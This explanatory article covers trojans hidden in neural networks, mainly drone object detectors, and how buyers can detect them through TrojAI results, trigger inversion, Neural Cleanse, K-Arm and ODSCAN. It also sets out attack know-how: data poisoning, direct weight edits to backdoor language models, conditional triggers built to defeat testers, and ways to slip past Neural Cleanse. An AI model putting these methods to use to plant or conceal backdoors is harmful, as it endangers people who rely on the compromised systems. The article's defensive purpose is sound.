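# Trojan detection for neural networks before deployment in drones, security systems and device fleets

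## What a neural-network trojan is and why a buyer must look for it

A neural-network trojan is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a neural network and that appears only when a chosen signal is present in the input. For example, an army or a border agency might buy an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image and names each one, to find vehicles in drone footage. In every acceptance trial, the detector finds cars and trucks as well as the supplier promised. But it draws no box around a truck with a certain mark painted on its roof. This mark, known to whoever planted the trojan, is called the trigger. Many papers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

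A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs boxes around objects and the objects' names. A program sets the weights through training. It runs the network on labelled examples, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times. The result is a file that may contain millions of numbers. An engineer can read the lines of ordinary software and object to one, but a file of weights has no separate line to check for how the network handles trucks or painted roofs.

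Two figures describe a trojaned model. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the trojan has its intended effect. If the trojan is meant to hide trucks, and the model draws no box around 188 of 200 trucks carrying the trigger, the rate is 94%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate but also high clean accuracy, because a model with poor clean accuracy fails the buyer's first test.

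### Origins

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the attack on image networks, and their main experiment is close to the drone case. They trained a standard object detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, then trained three more copies after adding images of stop signs that carried a small sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) and were labelled "speed limit". These three models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On signs without stickers, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the model trained without the added images. Most of this evidence comes from stickers added digitally. The only physical test used a single stop sign near the researchers' office. They put a yellow Post-it on it, and the trojaned model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

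The averages hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. The model with the bomb trigger got only 76.3% of them right, compared with 88.3% for the clean model. A buyer with a clean version of the same network could have noticed this 12-point gap, but buyers do not normally have one.

Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons (the network's individual computing units) in the last image-processing layer that became active only when the sticker was in view. These groups survived when the researchers retrained the later layers on Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting a bought model. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while one derived from a network without the trojan scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Adapting a model to local conditions with clean data therefore does not guarantee that a trojan will be removed.

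The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019. Its goal was to develop software that finds trojans in a finished system before anyone deploys it, according to the programme's official page, IARPA's *TrojAI*. IARPA first planned two years of work and then extended it, according to its article *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024); a second phase, from 2022, covered repair as well as detection. Research teams under four organisations wrote detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on models it had withheld from them. The final report of January 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models built for these tests, about half of them trojaned. The models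 include image classifiers, object detectors, language models and malware filters.

### Errors, adversarial examples and malicious code

Every detector misses some trucks, and a strange mark on a roof can confuse even an honestly trained one. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs, the accuracy of their honestly trained network fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a network they had trojaned to give random wrong answers fell to 1.3%. Their formal definition allows for ordinary mistakes. A trojaned model must reach the buyer's target accuracy on the buyer's own held-out images, and its answer on inputs with the trigger must differ from an honestly trained model's, so a mistake that both models make does not count as trojan behavior.

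In practice, it is hard to tell a trojan from an ordinary misclassification. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detection method mistook an ordinary misclassification for a trojan. The test team trained its models to high accuracy partly to make the two easier to distinguish.

An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a finished network fail. The attacker searches for a weakness the network already has and must accept whatever odd-looking pattern the search finds. An attacker planting a trojan first picks a mark, called the trigger, as inconspicuous as he likes, and then shapes the network to respond to it. The two attacks can look alike from outside. A patch that makes a network miss a truck might be either, and some researchers have used adversarial patterns as trojan triggers. Gu and colleagues expected trojans to remain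 possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with particular properties differently.

Malicious code is easier to distinguish from a neural-network trojan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a model into its weights and the code that runs them. An attacker who tampers with the code, or hides code in the model file, is spreading malware, which can run as soon as the file is loaded. Malware scanners are the first defence against it. A trojan in the weights adds no code, so the drone's processor performs the model's usual multiplications, but on weights that an attacker has altered. In general computing, "trojan" means a harmful program disguised as a harmless one, so a news report of a trojan in an AI model may well be about malware.

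A definition based on intent is hard to apply when nobody knows the intent. Suppose a purchased detector misreads every truck under a red tarpaulin as a market stall. The training images may have shown red tarpaulins mostly on stalls, so the network learned a shortcut. That would be a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness acquired by accident. Or someone may have deliberately mislabeled the red-covered trucks in the training set. Reese and colleagues describe this second kind of attack, in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car, and the attacker changes labels without altering the images. IARPA's own example is a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

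By the definition above, the tarpaulin is a trojan only in the second history. But both histories could leave much the same weights, and there is no clean copy of the model to compare with. Microsoft also allows that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that resembles a planted trojan. Evidence of intent therefore has to come from the training images, or from records of who labelled them and when, rather than from the model. Intent matters little to the decision to field the detector, because an opponent who notices the weakness can exploit it with red tarpaulins either way. It matters a great deal afterwards, because if someone planted the fault, everything else from that supplier is suspect and an adversary may already be planning around it.

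### Three routes in

Reese and colleagues sort attacks by the point at which the attacker interferes. The most common method in the research literature is to poison the training data. In the simplest version, described in NIST's *TrojAI* (2019), the attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set. Later attacks that Reese and colleagues review needed 1% in one setting and as little as 0.005% in others. Even an honest supplier can deliver a trojaned model, because anyone who can slip material into a public dataset can tamper with the models trained on it.

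Poisoning a model has also become cheaper. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, got a language model to write exploitable code reliably after ten poisoned examples, in about an hour and for under $100. The experiment used further training on a code-writing model, so its price is only a rough guide to the cost of poisoning a drone detector.

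The second route is to edit the weights directly, which requires no training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports a method named Lazarus that plants a trojan in a language model by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The attacker needs write access to the stored model file, which they might get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. An honest supplier with weak security could therefore deliver a trojaned model, and an attacker could also alter a model after it has been approved.

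In the third route, the attacker changes the network's architecture, for instance the function that each layer applies to its sums, and leaves the data and weights alone. TrojAI excluded this route. Reese and colleagues argue that most networks follow published designs, so a buyer can compare the network received with the design and ask the supplier to explain any difference. This check is possible only if the buyer receives the network in a form that shows its structure.

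### The buyer's position

TrojAI took the perspective of a customer who has outsourced the development of a model and must decide whether to accept it. The customer has the weights and perhaps a few clean images, but cannot see the training data or the training process. (In the programme's repair rounds, the testers could choose whether to supply any sample data.) Reese and colleagues argue that this limited access is normal for organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt an existing model to a new task. Having the training data would not settle whether to accept the model either. TrojAI's documentation mentions collections of a billion items, which nobody can clean or monitor by hand.

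A buyer can always test for accuracy. Suppose the drone detector handles 10,000 test images without an error. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than roughly 0.03%, or three images in ten thousand. This bound applies only to images of the kind in the test, and only if the buyer drew them independently and at random. If none of them shows the painted mark, the test doesn't measure the error rate on images that do, and a detector that misses every marked truck could still get all 10,000 right.

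A random test sample is unlikely to include an image with the mark. If one field image in a million carries it, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Attackers are likely to choose rare marks, since the TrojAI documentation lists rarity as a condition of an effective trigger, so that the trojan does not activate on test sets or in daily use. Even if a marked truck does appear, the buyer sees only one missed vehicle, and real detectors miss many. The trojan-free sign network in *BadNets* got one sign in ten wrong.

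Painting random marks onto test images doesn't help much either. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares has 2^100 possible patterns, about 10^30, even without varying colour, size or position. The effective search is smaller because a trojan may also respond to near-copies of its trigger, as Microsoft found in language models, but a buyer still needs a better method than guessing.

### Cases outside the laboratory

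It is not known how often this happens to real buyers. Reese and colleagues describe most of the publicly disclosed cases as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts at poisoning. Experiments with TrojAI detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. But these experiments would not cover a detector that a defence supplier built to order, and they would count a model as clean if the scanning methods missed its trojan. Reese and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee of safety.

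The incidents reported later in 2026 involved malicious code. In May, The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) described a counterfeit of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The counterfeit delivered password-stealing software and showed about 244,000 downloads, a number the attackers had probably inflated. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) checked 77,974 public models for malicious behaviour on the host computer and flagged 23 as suspicious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reported four real malware samples to Hugging Face.

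*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report from November, describes the case nearest to a trojan. A security specialist examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had appended a Windows program to the model file after the weights. They had also changed the template that frames each conversation so that every reply opened with a command to extract and run the program. The harmful behaviour came from the template and needed no trigger. These searches targeted code and suspicious instructions, so they could hardly have found a trojan in the weights of an image detector.

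Help Net Security adds that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique, which edits a model's weights. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam, who thinks the research warrants preparation but its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He has a point about frequency, because nobody has an incident record from which to estimate how often such attacks happen. A buyer still has reason to look for trojans, because the attack takes few resources and an accuracy test cannot detect it.

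## Trojans in drone image analysis

For every video frame, an object detector outputs a list of boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, a class label such as "truck", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Other software may count the boxes, put them on a map or sound an alert. A crew watching several feeds at once may act on the list and hardly look at the footage.

YOLOv3, an older detector that researchers still use, starts its list of detected objects by laying three grids of different fineness over the image. It proposes three boxes for each cell, which makes 4,032 proposals for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. For each proposal, the network calculates coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for every class. Conventional code then discards proposals whose confidence is below a threshold, say 0.5. Several of the remaining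 boxes usually cover the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest confidence and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. Faster R-CNN instead picks out regions likely to contain objects and then classifies them. DETR, which uses the transformer architecture also found in language models, outputs a fixed number of boxes and needs no suppression step.

A trojan can change any of these numbers. Lowering a truck's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4 is enough to hide the truck, because the code then discards its box. *Phantom* (2026) describes trojans that exploit the suppression step.

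### Four effects on a box

Reese and colleagues list four ways a trigger can change an object detector's output: it can delete a bounding box, add one, move one or change a box's label.

An attacker who wants to move unnoticed can use a trojan that makes the detector leave out an object. A truck would still be in the footage, but the crew would get no prompt to look for it, and the detector's list of objects would be the same as for an empty road. In one TrojAI example, the detector draws a box around every zebra in a picture except the one with a patch on it.

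A trojan that adds a false detection box can send the crew after an object that isn't there. In the second of TrojAI's two object-detection rounds, the false box surrounded the trigger, according to NIST's documentation page, *object-detection-feb2023*. With such a trojan, a few painted boards in a field could show up as a column of trucks and draw a second drone away from its task. This is probably the easiest effect to catch, because anyone who zooms in will see a board, but a crew that has had too many false alerts may stop zooming in.

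Each moved box was shifted up, down or sideways by its own size. For a six-metre truck, that can mean an error of six metres, enough to put its coordinates on the next car or on a house. A person looking at the screen would notice the empty box beside the truck, but software that sends the coordinates to another system would pass on the wrong ones.

A changed label is harder to notice because the bounding box is still in the right place. In an example from the TrojAI documentation, the model labels a person wearing a target symbol as a teddy bear. A more serious attack would make it label an army truck as a bus, or a bus as an army truck. The second error could lead a crew to recommend a strike on civilians.

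Each effect on existing boxes can be local or global. A local trigger affects only the object that carries it, while a global one affects every object of a class in the frame and can lie in the background. *BadDet* (2022), an early study of trojans in detectors, pastes the trigger into training images at the corner of one object's box for local mislabelling and at the corner of the whole image for global mislabelling. With a global deletion trojan, one tarpaulin on the ground could hide a convoy without any markings on the trucks. It would also be more conspicuous, since a crew may well notice if every truck drops off the list when the tarpaulin comes into view. A tester has to allow for both types, because checking only the object under the patch will miss changes elsewhere in the frame.

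*AnywhereDoor* (2025) measures the attack success rate per box. It runs the model on each image with and without the trigger, compares the two lists of detected boxes, and takes the share of targeted boxes that changed as the attacker intended. An attack with a high rate per box can still fail to hide a convoy. If each of ten trucks has a 90% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, all ten disappear only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Video gives the detector more chances to find a truck, and a truck found in a few frames each second appears as a flickering box. But tracking software often ignores a box that lasts for a single frame, and neighbouring frames are so alike that a detector that fails on one tends to fail on the others.

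### Triggers that work only under conditions

A tester who guesses the right patch can still miss the trojan, because many TrojAI models contained conditional triggers, which work only on one class of object, in one place or in one colour. A square patch might hide trucks but not cars, or work only on the rear left of the roof, or work when it is red but not when it is blue. In the second detector round, the builders also made triggers depend on texture and shape, so that a red square worked but a red triangle did not.

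To create such a condition, the builders included counterexamples in the training data. They put the patch on the wrong class or in the wrong place and kept the correct label, so the network learned to ignore the patch in those cases. They also added images like these to the training data of some clean models. A model's training images can therefore contain many odd patches even if the model has no trojan.

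Triggers that work only under certain conditions require more tests to find. Suppose a detector has 15 classes, and a tester tries nine positions on the object and eight colours. One patch shape then needs 15 × 9 × 8 = 1,080 combinations, or 21,600 images at 20 images each. A computer can test these quickly, but each additional shape needs another 21,600. A tester who finds one trigger may also have missed others, because TrojAI put up to four triggers into a single model, each with its own source class and target class.

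The colour of the patch does little to help a tester find a trojan. *BadDet+* (2026) trained trojans into two types of street-scene detector using blue, green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares, and found very similar attack success rates. One of the detectors lost noticeably more accuracy on ordinary images with the multicoloured square. Otherwise, an attacker can apparently choose any colour that suits the location.

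A patch can make a clean detector fail, as with the yellow square on traffic signs. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, placed random patterns on car roofs in aerial images as a control. Their detector had no Trojan, yet its mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 56.2% to 20.0%. A detector's failure to find a patched car is therefore weak evidence of a Trojan. Stronger evidence would be one patch that reduces detection far more than other patches of the same size.

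*CIS-BA* (2025) uses a spatial relation between two objects as the trigger instead of a patch, so each object can be harmless alone. In a drone's view, the trigger might be a truck parked at a certain distance from a certain kind of car. Testing patches on single vehicles would never set it off. However, ordinary traffic may produce the arrangement by chance and set off the trojan when the attacker does not intend it.

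TrojAI also used colour filters over the whole image as triggers, such as a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues call these "instagram-triggers". Many detection methods search for a small region that changes the output sharply, but these triggers have no such region. A tester can easily run the acceptance images through a few hundred colour filters, but a clean detector's accuracy also changes with the look of the image. Simulated weather and lighting, without any patch, lowered the score of Woo and Lee's detector from 56.2% to 34.2%.

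An opponent on the ground could tint a drone's picture only with access to its camera settings or video software. Otherwise, he would have to choose a tint that occurs naturally, such as that of low evening sun, and move at that hour. TrojAI's documentation allows for natural triggers like this, which appear only at times the attacker can predict.

### What a painted trigger must survive

The image of a mark on a roof passes through air, lens, sensor and video link before it reaches the network. For a camera pointing straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers equals the altitude times the width of a sensor pixel, divided by the focal length. A small drone camera with 2.4-micrometre pixels and an 8.8-millimetre lens covers 5 cm of ground per pixel at an altitude of about 183 m, and 30 cm per pixel at 1,100 m.

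At 5 cm per pixel, a 50 cm patch covers about 10 by 10 pixels, enough for a simple design such as a few thick stripes. At 30 cm per pixel, the same patch is less than two pixels across and blends into the roof as a slight change of colour. To span ten pixels at that resolution, the patch would have to be 3 m wide, and a truck is only about 2.5 m wide.

The relevant size of a trigger is the number of pixels it covers in the image that enters the network. If software shrinks a frame from 3,840 pixels across to 960, each pixel covers 20 cm instead of 5 cm, and the 50 cm patch is only 2.5 pixels across. Cutting the frame into full-resolution tiles preserves the detail of both small vehicles and the trigger.

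Other losses come on top:

- **Angle.** If the camera looks 60 degrees away from vertical at the same altitude, the roof is twice as far away and foreshortened by half. The 10-by-10 patch shrinks to about 5 by 2.5 pixels.
- **Blur.** A drone flying at 15 m/s with an exposure of a hundredth of a second moves 15 cm while the shutter is open, which smears the patch over three pixels at 5 cm per pixel.
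- **Light.** Shade darkens the paint and direct sun can wash it out, so a colour condition may fail.
- **Compression.** Video encoders discard fine detail first, and they commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. A 10-by-10 patch then keeps only about 5 by 5 colour values.

Woo and Lee measured the combined effect on real cars. They used adversarial patches made with full knowledge of the detector's weights, but a printed trojan trigger would face the same weather and kind of camera. Their roof patch was about 119 by 84 cm, four times the area of the 50 cm patch. They filmed 5,225 frames of a side street from the height of a ten-storey building, about 40 m, and 2,126 frames of a car park from a drone at about 60 m. They divided the detector's average objectness score for a car with the patch by its average score without it.

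In the side street, the roof patch cut the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. In the car park, it cut the score to 21% in the shade but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. If a car normally scores 0.9, a cut to 75% leaves 0.68, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the detector would still mark the car for the crew. Digital tests also poorly predicted which design would work best. In those tests, strips laid on the ground around the car reduced objectness by 86% and the roof patch reduced it by 73%, but in the street the strips were less effective than the patch.

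A planted trojan might hold up better than these patches, because its maker can train the network to respond to a blurred or shaded trigger. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), for example, varies the trigger's size during training to account for distance, and *DETOUR* (2026) trains with the trigger seen from several viewpoints. Such training can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. If the drone always flies at a height where each pixel covers 30 cm, a buyer can give small patterned patches low priority and concentrate on large plain areas of colour and arrangements of objects.

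This reasoning applies only to marks in the scene. Someone who can alter the video between the camera and the network can insert a trigger pixel by pixel, whatever the drone's altitude.

Trigger size needs a separate calculation for thermal cameras, which many surveillance drones carry. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) attacks detectors of people and cars in thermal images with a trigger that stands out by temperature instead of colour. By default, the trigger is a fifth of the length and width of the object's bounding box. On a 4.5 by 1.8 m car, this is 90 by 36 cm, or about 18 by 7 pixels at 5 cm per pixel. Thermal sensors usually have far fewer pixels than daylight cameras, so a drone would have to fly lower or use a longer lens to record the trigger at that resolution.

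### TrojAI's two object-detection rounds

Two of TrojAI's test rounds, each with its own batch of models, used object detectors. The first, Round 10, dates from the summer of 2022. Reese and colleagues count 432 models, split equally among sets for training the detection software, testing it and a final holdout. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the、models were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and half of the 144 models in the training set were trojaned.

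Round 13, which opened in March 2023, is closer to the drone case. It was meant to test whether detection software that works on one kind of image also works on another, such as aerial pictures. It was also meant to examine spare capacity, the part of a network's ability to learn that its task leaves unused. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told participants that the new models had more spare capacity than the COCO models. Such networks might absorb a trojan more easily, which might make it easier or harder to find.

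Some of the Round 13 models were trained on synthetic images, which the team made by pasting invented traffic signs onto street scenes from Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, or the video game GTA5. Others were trained on real overhead images from DOTA_v2, a public benchmark for aerial object detection, according to NIST's page. Reese and colleagues show a real scene in which the trigger sits in a roundabout, where it could pass for public art, and the detector puts one box in the wrong place. They don't name the image's source, but it is probably DOTA. A trigger like this would be hard to spot by eye, since drone footage is full of roundabouts, murals, roof signs and painted car parks.

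NIST's page lists 512 models in the round (128 for training, 192 for testing and 192 in the holdout), while Reese and colleagues list 486 (121, 185 and 180). Neither source explains the difference. Another 1,119 models were left over because they missed the accuracy target or because the team had made more than it needed.

The detection software had ten minutes of computing time per model. Each training model came with 20 clean example images. The trojaned models also came with examples that showed the trigger working, which a real buyer would not have.

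The round's results have two limits for a drone buyer. First, the team built no DETR models on the aerial images because training was unstable, so all the aerial detectors are SSD (a single-stage design, like YOLOv3) or Faster R-CNN. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about drones that run a transformer such as DETR. Second, the team inserted the triggers by editing images, not by photographing physical triggers from the air, so a trigger in the round may be sharper or smaller than any that would work from the air.

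### Experiments with trojans in aerial vision

Researchers have planted trojans in networks for overhead images since at least 2022, at first mostly in networks that classify a whole scene or label each pixel. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) illustrates the attack on aerial land-use pictures and also mentions a trojan in the policy a group of drones uses to divide computing work. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) separates the coarse shapes of a trigger image from its fine detail and blends only the coarse part into the picture, so that a viewer sees nothing unusual. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, blend their trigger into the terrain. These digital triggers suit an attacker who can access the image files, and such a faint blend would be very hard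 to reproduce with paint.

In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attack object detectors. They poison two public sets of overhead images, DIOR and NWPU VHR-10, either by changing an object's class label or by shifting its labelled bounding box so that the network learns to put the box in the wrong place. The shifted box takes in extra background, which helps with a difficulty peculiar to aerial images, where an object may be so small that the network has little to attach a trojan to. In the abstract, they claim the best attack performance to date but give neither a success rate nor a trigger size.

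Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, flew a custom-built aircraft over landing pads and took more than 5,000 images from the video footage. They digitally added a trigger, a 5-by-5 chessboard pattern, to 30% of the training images and trained VGG16, a standard image classifier, to recognise the pads in images of 224 by 224 pixels. The trojaned model classified 96.4% of clean images and 73.3% of the images in the triggered set correctly.

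The paper reports accuracy but doesn't give the share of images in the triggered set that carried the chessboard, so the attack success rate could be low or high. If all of them carried it, the trigger worked on at most 26.7%, which would make the trojan weak. If only 30% did, as in the training data, the model must have got about 80% of those images wrong. The attack also poisoned 30% of the training data, a large share that a dishonest supplier could manage but someone slipping images into a public dataset probably could not.

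Better physical evidence comes from tests at ground level. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses a T-shirt as the trigger, and the detector draws no box around the person wearing it. Across 19 videos with different distances, angles and lighting, the attack success rate was close to 100%. It averaged 78% on a detector called CenterNet in tests of transfer learning, where a customer adapts a trojaned model to a new task. However, a T-shirt fills much of a person's outline at street level, while a camera directly overhead records mostly head and shoulders. A buyer who suspects that a particular mark is a trigger could test it much as Woo and Lee did, by printing it, laying it on a roof and flying over it at the working altitude in both sun and shade.

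## Finding a trojan by reconstructing its trigger

The buyer usually has no particular trigger to suspect, so trigger inversion derives a candidate from the model itself. A program searches for a pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different images. Such a pattern has to be large in a clean model, because it must outweigh what each image shows, but a small one can be enough in a trojaned model, because the attacker trained the network to let the trigger override everything else. If one patch the size of a roof hatch makes the model label pictures of cars, trucks and buses as "market stall", then "market stall" may be the trojan's target class, the answer the attacker wanted.

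The search works much like training, which adjusts the model's weights by following the gradient, a measure of how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. In trigger inversion, the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the pattern's colours to push the model towards the wrong answer. The gradient shows how to change the colours, so the program doesn't have to try them one by one. The buyer needs the model file, some clean images and a graphics processor, but no example of the trigger.

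### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image. They describe a trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the image *x* at that point. The stamped image is then

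x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

calculated pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. At a mask value of 0.5, a roof pixel of brightness 200 and a pattern pixel of brightness 40 give 120. Nobody can half-paint a roof in this way, but a gradient search needs quantities that it can change in small steps.

For one class *t*, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

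ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over all the clean images together. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives class *t* a high probability. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. Without it, the program could paste a complete picture of a market stall over every image and call that a trigger. The factor λ sets the price of size, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the stamped images still land in class *t*. The result is approximately the smallest patch that does the job.

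The program runs one such search for every class, so a traffic-sign model with 43 classes yields 43 patches. Patch size depends on the resolution of the images and on how much the classes differ, so no fixed size can serve as the cutoff for a suspicious patch. Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore look for a patch that is far smaller than the others.

Suppose a classifier has ten vehicle classes and the searches return masks of 96, 104, 88, 110, 92, 100, 21, 107, 85 and 98 pixels. The median, the middle value once they are in order, is 97. The distances from 97 are 1, 7, 9, 13, 5, 3, 76, 10, 12 and 1. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which is on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 11.9. The index is 6.4 for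 the class with the 21-pixel mask and 1.0 for the class with the 85-pixel mask. The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so it flags only the class with the 21-pixel mask.

The ordinary standard deviation would work less well here because the outlier inflates it. With the same ten numbers, the suspicious class would score below 3 instead of 6.4.

In the same example, the test flags only masks smaller than 97 − 2 × 11.9, or about 73 pixels, so a model passes if the smallest patch that sets off its trojan covers 75 pixels. A model with several trojans can also pass. If four of the ten classes had masks of 21 to 30 pixels, the test would still flag all four. With a fifth small mask, of 33 pixels, the median would fall to 65.5, the typical distance would rise to 38.5, and the test would flag nothing.

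Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the test on six trojaned classifiers, four of which they had poisoned themselves using a square that covered about 1% of the image. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. In one trojaned model, which recognises 1,283 faces, the test also flagged 23 clean classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the line by chance and be falsely flagged, or nearly two in a clean model with 80 classes. The few clean models in the experiment had fewer false flags than that.

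The reconstructed patch may not look like the attacker's. In one face model the planted square covered 576 pixels, and the reconstructed patch covered 171. In two others the reconstruction was about a tenth of the original size or less (311 pixels instead of 3,481 in one of them) and sat in a different part of the image. The penalty on size removes pixels that the trojan doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape. A buyer can use the reconstructed patch as evidence that something is wrong with the model, but shouldn't rely on it to search for the physical trigger, such as a mark on a roof.

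### The cost of searching every class

For a model that recognizes 1,283 faces, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang, Yao and colleagues estimated that a full scan of larger face-recognition models could take up to 17 days. They found that the ranking of the classes settles after about ten rounds of adjustment and that most later rounds only refine the patches. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping the searches early, then finishing them only for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

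K-Arm, by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, spends more of its computing time on the most promising classes. The name comes from a puzzle about a gambler who must decide which slot machine arm to pull next without knowing the odds. K-Arm works on one class briefly, then chooses the next. It favours classes whose patch is already small or is shrinking fast, because an injected trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one. It makes part of the choice at random, so that a class with a slow start gets another turn.

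In one TrojAI model that Reese and colleagues describe, the true target class had a very large patch after the first round and ranked behind many other classes until the fifth. A program that kept only the classes with the smallest patches after round one would have dropped it, but K-Arm also considers how fast each patch shrinks, and the class eventually stood out. According to the same account, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older method, ABS, and was slightly more accurate. These are the developers' own figures, because the teams that took part in TrojAI wrote up their own methods for the final report.

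### Why object detectors are harder

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector makes thousands of proposals, and a trojan can delete, add, move or relabel boxes. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts the combinations a program would face in reconstructing a trigger that adds a false box. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about two billion different rectangles. The trigger could occupy any of them, the false box could appear in any of them, and the attacker could have chosen any class. For 15 classes, that makes 15 × (2 × 10⁹)², or 6 × 10¹⁹, combinations, not counting the possible pixel patterns of the trigger.

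The code that filters the proposals causes a different problem, because it either keeps a box in the final list or removes it. If a small change to the patch raises a removed box's confidence from 0.01 to 0.02, the list stays the same, so the program can't detect the improvement.

Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS, once adapted to object detection, needed about 50 hours per model on average, 300 times TrojAI's ten-minute limit.

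ODSCAN avoids the filtering problem by working on the raw proposals. It narrows the search using a few observations about how detectors behave. First, a trigger far from an object rarely has a reliable effect on the detector's output for that object, so ODSCAN tries patches only on and around objects. Second, the detector's own proposals cover the image densely. An SSD detector makes 8,732 proposals. When Cheng and colleagues drew 100 rectangles at random, most overlapped well with at least one of them. ODSCAN can therefore search only those 8,732 boxes and ignore the other two billion possible boxes.

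The third observation is that moving a box also amounts to changing the class of proposals. Every proposal has a class, and "background" counts as one. If a trigger seems to push the box around a truck to the right, a proposal on the truck has changed from "truck" to "background", and a proposal beside it has changed from "background" to "truck". Hiding a truck involves only the first change, and making one appear involves only the second. All four effects are therefore changes to the class of certain proposals, which Neural Cleanse could already produce for a whole image.

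### ODSCAN step by step

The first phase chooses class pairs. With 15 classes plus background, there are 240 ways to turn one class into another, too many to search each one fully. The program pastes random patches on or near objects of each class and records how much the detector's score for every other class rises. It then keeps the five pairs with the highest average scores. This can work even though random patches seldom set off a trojan, because poisoning leaves the trojan's two classes so close together that a small trigger can turn one into the other, and even a wrong patch tends to raise the score.

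The second phase searches for a trigger for each of the five pairs. For the first 20 rounds of adjustment, the program pushes every proposal near the object towards the target class, because it has not yet identified which ones the attacker trained. Most of these proposals will never change. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the loss barely fell during these rounds, but confidence in the target class rose slightly for a few proposals. For the next ten rounds, the program multiplies each proposal's loss by its current confidence in the target class, so a proposal at 0.3 counts 300 times as much as one at 0.001. This concentrates the search on the proposals that respond, and in the example the loss then dropped quickly.

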